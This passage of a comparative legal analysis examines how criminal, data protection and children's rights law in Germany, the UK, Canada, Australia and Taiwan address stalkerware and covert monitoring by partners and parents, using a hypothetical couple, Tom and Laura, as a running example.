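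Germany's stalking offense, section 238, doesn't reliably fill this gap. It covers data spying against the victim, and since 2021 it has carried a sentence of up to five years in especially serious cases, which can include the use of a program made for digital spying. But the association, citing a decision by the higher regional court in Hamburg, argues that the section's catch-all clause doesn't cover technical surveillance. One legal commentary would include such surveillance only if the stalker tells the victim about it, which would exclude a man who secretly tracks his wife's location.

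Data protection law offers another route to prosecution, mainly when money is involved. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of private detectives who had secretly attached GPS trackers to cars for paying clients. A husband who does the tracking himself, unpaid, is harder to prosecute under this kind of rule, although the current law also covers some people who misuse data to harm someone.

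A draft law that the justice ministry circulated in April 2026 would add section 202e, which would punish unauthorized surveillance using information or communication technology. It closely follows Article 6, including the requirements that the surveillance be repeated or continuous and likely to cause serious harm.

The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung supports the new offense but wants to remove both requirements. Victims usually don't know how long a tracker or hidden app was there before they found it, so prosecutors may be unable to show this. The harm is also hard to predict, because it often comes from what the stalker does next. If Tom uses Laura's location to ambush her, a court would have to decide whether the tracking or the ambush caused her injuries. These objections are strong, since removing an app may also remove the proof of when it was installed.

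However, the association itself warns that if the limits were removed, section 202e could cover ordinary apps containing code that collects people's location without valid permission. German prosecutors might then have to pursue international advertising companies under a law meant for abusive partners.

The German cabinet approved the bill in October, according to Bundesregierung's *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt* (2026). Koever's *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* (2026) reports that the justice minister had revised it again, adding offenses for fake accounts and for accessing videos of rape. The wording on surveillance may have changed too, and parliament still has to pass the bill.

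### Germany's rules for sellers

Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime to produce or distribute a program whose purpose is data spying or interception. In 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the developer must have intended the program for such crimes and that this intention must be outwardly visible, for example in the company's advertising. A program that is merely suitable for them isn't covered. An app advertised as a way to catch cheating wives could meet that test. A dual-use app with the same functions and careful advertising probably wouldn't, so German prosecutors face much the same difficulty as American ones.

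A separate German law bans transmitting devices that are disguised as something else and meant for secretly listening to people or filming them. Even owning one is illegal. In 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator used an earlier version of this law against My Friend Cayla, a doll with a microphone and a wireless connection, and told parents to destroy it.

Later that year, the regulator banned children's watches that let parents listen in secretly. It had found that some parents used them to listen to teachers during lessons. These are rare examples of a government acting against surveillance products sold openly to parents.

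But the ban fits monitoring software poorly. An app may be disguised with a name like "System Service", but the phone it runs on still looks like a phone. The law also covers speech and pictures rather than texts or location.

### The United Kingdom: many offenses and one visible sign

British prosecutors can choose among several laws. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorized access to a computer, including a phone, with up to two years in prison. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it a crime to intercept messages, including those stored in the telecommunications system.

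In 2021, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales considered the meaning of "stored" in a case about EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals. French police had used malware to copy messages from users' phones, and the court treated those messages as stored in the system when the police took them. The case concerned police evidence, not domestic abuse, but the same reasoning would help a prosecutor whose suspect had copied old messages from his wife's phone. American interception law is much harder to apply to messages that have already arrived.

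In England and Wales, stalking law lists monitoring a person's internet use, email or other electronic communication as an example of stalking. The most serious form carries up to ten years in prison. Controlling or coercive behavior is a separate offense that carries up to five years. It covers repeated or continuous conduct that seriously affects a partner, former partner or relative, so a court can consider Tom's monitoring together with his threats and his control of Laura's money.

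In 2018, a British court jailed a man for stalking after he listened to his estranged wife through the microphone in a wall-mounted tablet that controlled their home's heating and lighting. He used no stalkerware, which shows the advantage of defining an offense by the behavior rather than the tool.

Sellers can commit a crime under Britain's Computer Misuse Act if they supply a program intending it for illegal access or believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The word "likely" could make this offence broader than Germany's. There seems to be no published British conviction of a company for selling a parental control app that customers used on partners.

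Parents have more freedom, but not blanket permission. The offense of coercive behavior doesn't cover a person's behavior toward a child under 16 for whom they are responsible. The interception law has no similar exception for parents, and it normally requires both the sender and the recipient to agree before an outsider may intercept a message. Read literally, it could make it a crime for a mother to use an app that copies her ten-year-old's chats. There is no known prosecution of this kind, and one would be hard to justify if she had acted openly to protect her child.

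The clearest British rule on secrecy applies to companies. The Children's Code, issued by the data protection regulator, says that online services that let parents monitor a child's activity or track their location should show the child an obvious sign while this is happening. Services should also explain parental controls in language suited to the child's age. For example, a young child might see a picture and hear a short explanation, while a teenager could read exactly what their parents receive.

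The code covers online services that children are likely to use. It isn't a criminal law, but courts and the regulator must take it into account, and breaches of the data protection rules behind it can lead to fines. A vendor of hidden software could argue that the code doesn't apply because the parent installs the app and opens the dashboard, so the child never uses the service. That reading would oddly exempt the most secretive apps from a rule against secrecy, though the general duty to be fair and transparent should still apply to them. No monitoring app is known to have been penalised for failing to show the sign.

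### Canada: strong duties, weak penalties

Canada's Criminal Code forbids intercepting private communications unless one of the people involved consents. It also criminalizes selling, buying or possessing a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. The American rule for sellers is similar, but Canada's also covers buyers. It is less certain whether an app counts as a device without the phone it runs on.

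Canadian courts may take a broader view of interception than most American ones. In *R. v. TELUS* (2013), police wanted a phone company to hand over copies of two customers' texts every day. The company already stored the messages, but the Supreme Court held that the police needed the stricter permission required for a wiretap. The case didn't involve interception by a private person, but it would make it harder for Tom to argue that his app didn't intercept messages because it copied each one a few seconds after it arrived.

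In 2019, Citizen Lab examined stalkerware companies' duties under PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for business. It concluded that these companies are responsible for monitored people's data and need especially strict security, even when a customer has a legitimate purpose. The companies it studied gave monitored people no clear way to have their data deleted and had no policy of telling them about leaks.

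The law's main weakness was that Canada's privacy commissioner could investigate and recommend changes but couldn't impose fines like those under the GDPR. Citizen Lab asked Parliament to add fines and to close loopholes that vendors might use to claim they were exempt. A bill that would have introduced large penalties lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended.

PIPEDA covers businesses, so it doesn't apply to the person doing the monitoring. Someone in Laura's position might be able to sue her partner instead. In *Jones v. Tsige* (2012), a bank employee had looked at the account of her partner's former wife at least 174 times. Ontario's Court of Appeal recognized a right to sue for deliberate intrusion into private affairs and awarded C$10,000. A hidden app can reveal far more than bank records, but a victim has to discover it and then pay for a lawsuit.

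The Criminal Code has no special rule allowing parents to consent for a child. A court could treat a secret parental recording as a crime if it read the text literally, or excuse it if it stressed parents' duty to protect their children.

### Australia: legal to buy, illegal to install

ASPI says that in Australia, buying spyware is legal but installing it is a crime. It argues that this puts the burden of proof on victims rather than on the market. Laura would have to find an app designed to stay hidden, while the company that sold it could keep advertising.

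Federal law also bans selling or possessing certain interception devices, and supplying programs for use in computer crimes. But the parental control defense again makes it hard to show that a product falls under either ban.

Prosecuting spyware sellers can take a lot of work. According to ASPI, the investigation that led to charges against a single developer in 2022 lasted years and involved about a dozen agencies around the world. ASPI wants import and distribution controls, and wants vendors to have to prove that their products have a legitimate use and that the data is secure.

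Australian state laws on surveillance differ. In New South Wales, it is generally a crime to track someone with a device without their consent, or to monitor a computer by interfering with it without permission from the person who controls it. Parents can argue that the tracking rule's exception for a "lawful purpose" covers them, but the exception doesn't specify how much tracking is acceptable. Victoria also restricts tracking devices, but its rule on monitoring what goes into and out of a computer applies only to law enforcement officers.

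New South Wales made coercive control a crime in July 2024, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Its definition of abusive behavior includes using technology to monitor a partner's activities, communications or movements. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to coerce or control a current or former partner. Queensland followed in May 2025 with a maximum of 14 years. These laws suit long-term monitoring better than a rule against the single act of installing software, but a court still has to determine what happened in the relationship.

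Since June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. They can sue individuals, whom business privacy law usually doesn't cover.

eSafety, the national online safety regulator, treats spyware in relationships as technology-facilitated abuse. It warns the public and supports survivors and frontline workers. Its main legal powers concern harmful material online, such as intimate images that someone has shared without consent. It can therefore help if Tom posts Laura's photos, but it has less direct power over an app that sends them only to him.

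### Taiwan: is suspicion a good enough reason?

Article 358 of Taiwan's Criminal Code sets a maximum of three years in prison for anyone who, "without reason", gets into another person's computer by entering their password, breaking its protection or exploiting a flaw. Article 359 covers taking, deleting or changing someone's electronic records, and the maximum is five years if this causes harm. Article 315-1 applies to secretly listening to or recording private conversations and activities.

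The words "without reason" may let a spouse argue that suspicion of an affair justified the spying. 陳 (2026), in *「科技輔助」虐待現象席捲全球 專家揭監控軟體入侵危機*, reports that courts disagree about whether such suspicion can justify getting into a spouse's phone, with some ruling that suspicion alone is no excuse. The article promotes a detective agency, so it is a weak source for how often courts take each view. The question still matters because almost anyone who spies on a partner can claim to have suspected something.

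Taiwan's stalking law, in force since 2022, covers monitoring a person or finding out their whereabouts. The conduct must be repeated or continuous, against the person's will and related to sex or gender. It must also frighten the person enough to affect their daily life, which is hard to apply to covert monitoring because someone who doesn't know about an app can't yet be afraid of it.

Police accepted 2,954 stalking cases in 2025, and about 87% of the victims were women, according to figures that 陳 attributes to the interior ministry. The figures don't show how many cases involved monitoring software. 陳's article describes a woman whose phone contained an app disguised as a system service, but it mentions no prosecution.

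Taiwan's code also has rules for suppliers. One punishes people who, for profit, provide tools that help others listen or record secretly. Another covers making programs specifically for computer crimes, if their use causes harm. Requiring that a program be made specifically for crime again favors dual-use products.

### What children's rights add

Every UN member except the United States has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and Taiwan, which isn't a UN member, has adopted it through its own law. The Convention protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy and correspondence. It also requires governments to protect children from violence and to respect parents' role in guiding them. It says this guidance should suit the child's "evolving capacities", meaning parents should leave more decisions to children as they become able to make them.

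General Comment 25, which the UN's child rights committee issued in 2021, applies children's rights to digital technology. It says parents' monitoring should be "proportionate and in accordance with the child's evolving capacities". It also warns that careless use of monitoring tools may stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up sensitive information.

Under another passage, digital surveillance of children, including automated processing of their data, shouldn't be routine, indiscriminate or done without the child's knowledge, and it should use the least intrusive method that will achieve the purpose. A broad reading would rule out a hidden app that summarizes all of a 15-year-old's chats every day. But the passage refers to schools, care settings and companies, while the sentence about parents is separate and doesn't expressly forbid secrecy. A parent with evidence that a man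 is grooming her daughter could therefore argue that a short period of secret monitoring is proportionate.

Spain's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2015. A mother had opened her daughter's Facebook account without permission because she saw signs that someone was sexually harassing the girl. The man accused of the harassment argued that the messages she found shouldn't count as evidence. The judges disagreed because the law can't oblige parents to protect their children and then deny them any means of checking when the signs of a crime are clear. The ruling depended on those signs, so it doesn't support reading a teenager's messages just in case.

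The committee's comment guides governments but doesn't bind parents directly, so a 16-year-old usually can't sue her father for violating it. The comment can still influence judges and regulators. The British rule on visible monitoring is one practical way to apply it.

### Where protection and privacy conflict

The EU directive says that surveillance can be legitimate, for example when parents monitor their children's location and online activity. German lawmakers take a similar view, and Neue Richter*innenvereinigung welcomes that the draft's explanation addresses parents' rights. It would also allow relatives to track an older person with dementia who may no longer be able to consent.

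These exceptions can also protect an abuser. If a father tracks his daughter's phone to find out where her mother now lives, he can claim to be exercising his parental rights. Article 6 refers to surveillance of a person to track "that person's movements", so his lawyer could add that the girl was under surveillance, not her mother. A prosecutor could answer that he was using the daughter's phone to watch them both. The directive states only that parental monitoring "can" be legitimate, so a court is free to examine what he was doing.

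The German draft would let victims ask a court to make online platforms reveal who is behind an account. Deutscher Juristinnenbund (2026), the German women lawyers' association, wants to extend this to software that runs as an online service, to curb cyberstalking. Laura could then find out whether Tom had bought the app on her phone. But a controlling man might pose as a victim to unmask an anonymous account in which his wife describes the abuse. The draft requires a judge's approval, which should stop some of these requests, though the judge may at first hear only the man's side.

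Criminal investigations also expose private data. To prove that Tom monitored Laura, police may need to examine both their phones. They could find her messages to her lawyer, her medical history and her sister's secrets, and Tom might see some of this in the case file. A broader offense lets more victims get help, but it also gives police a reason to search more phones, including those of parents falsely accused by a former partner.
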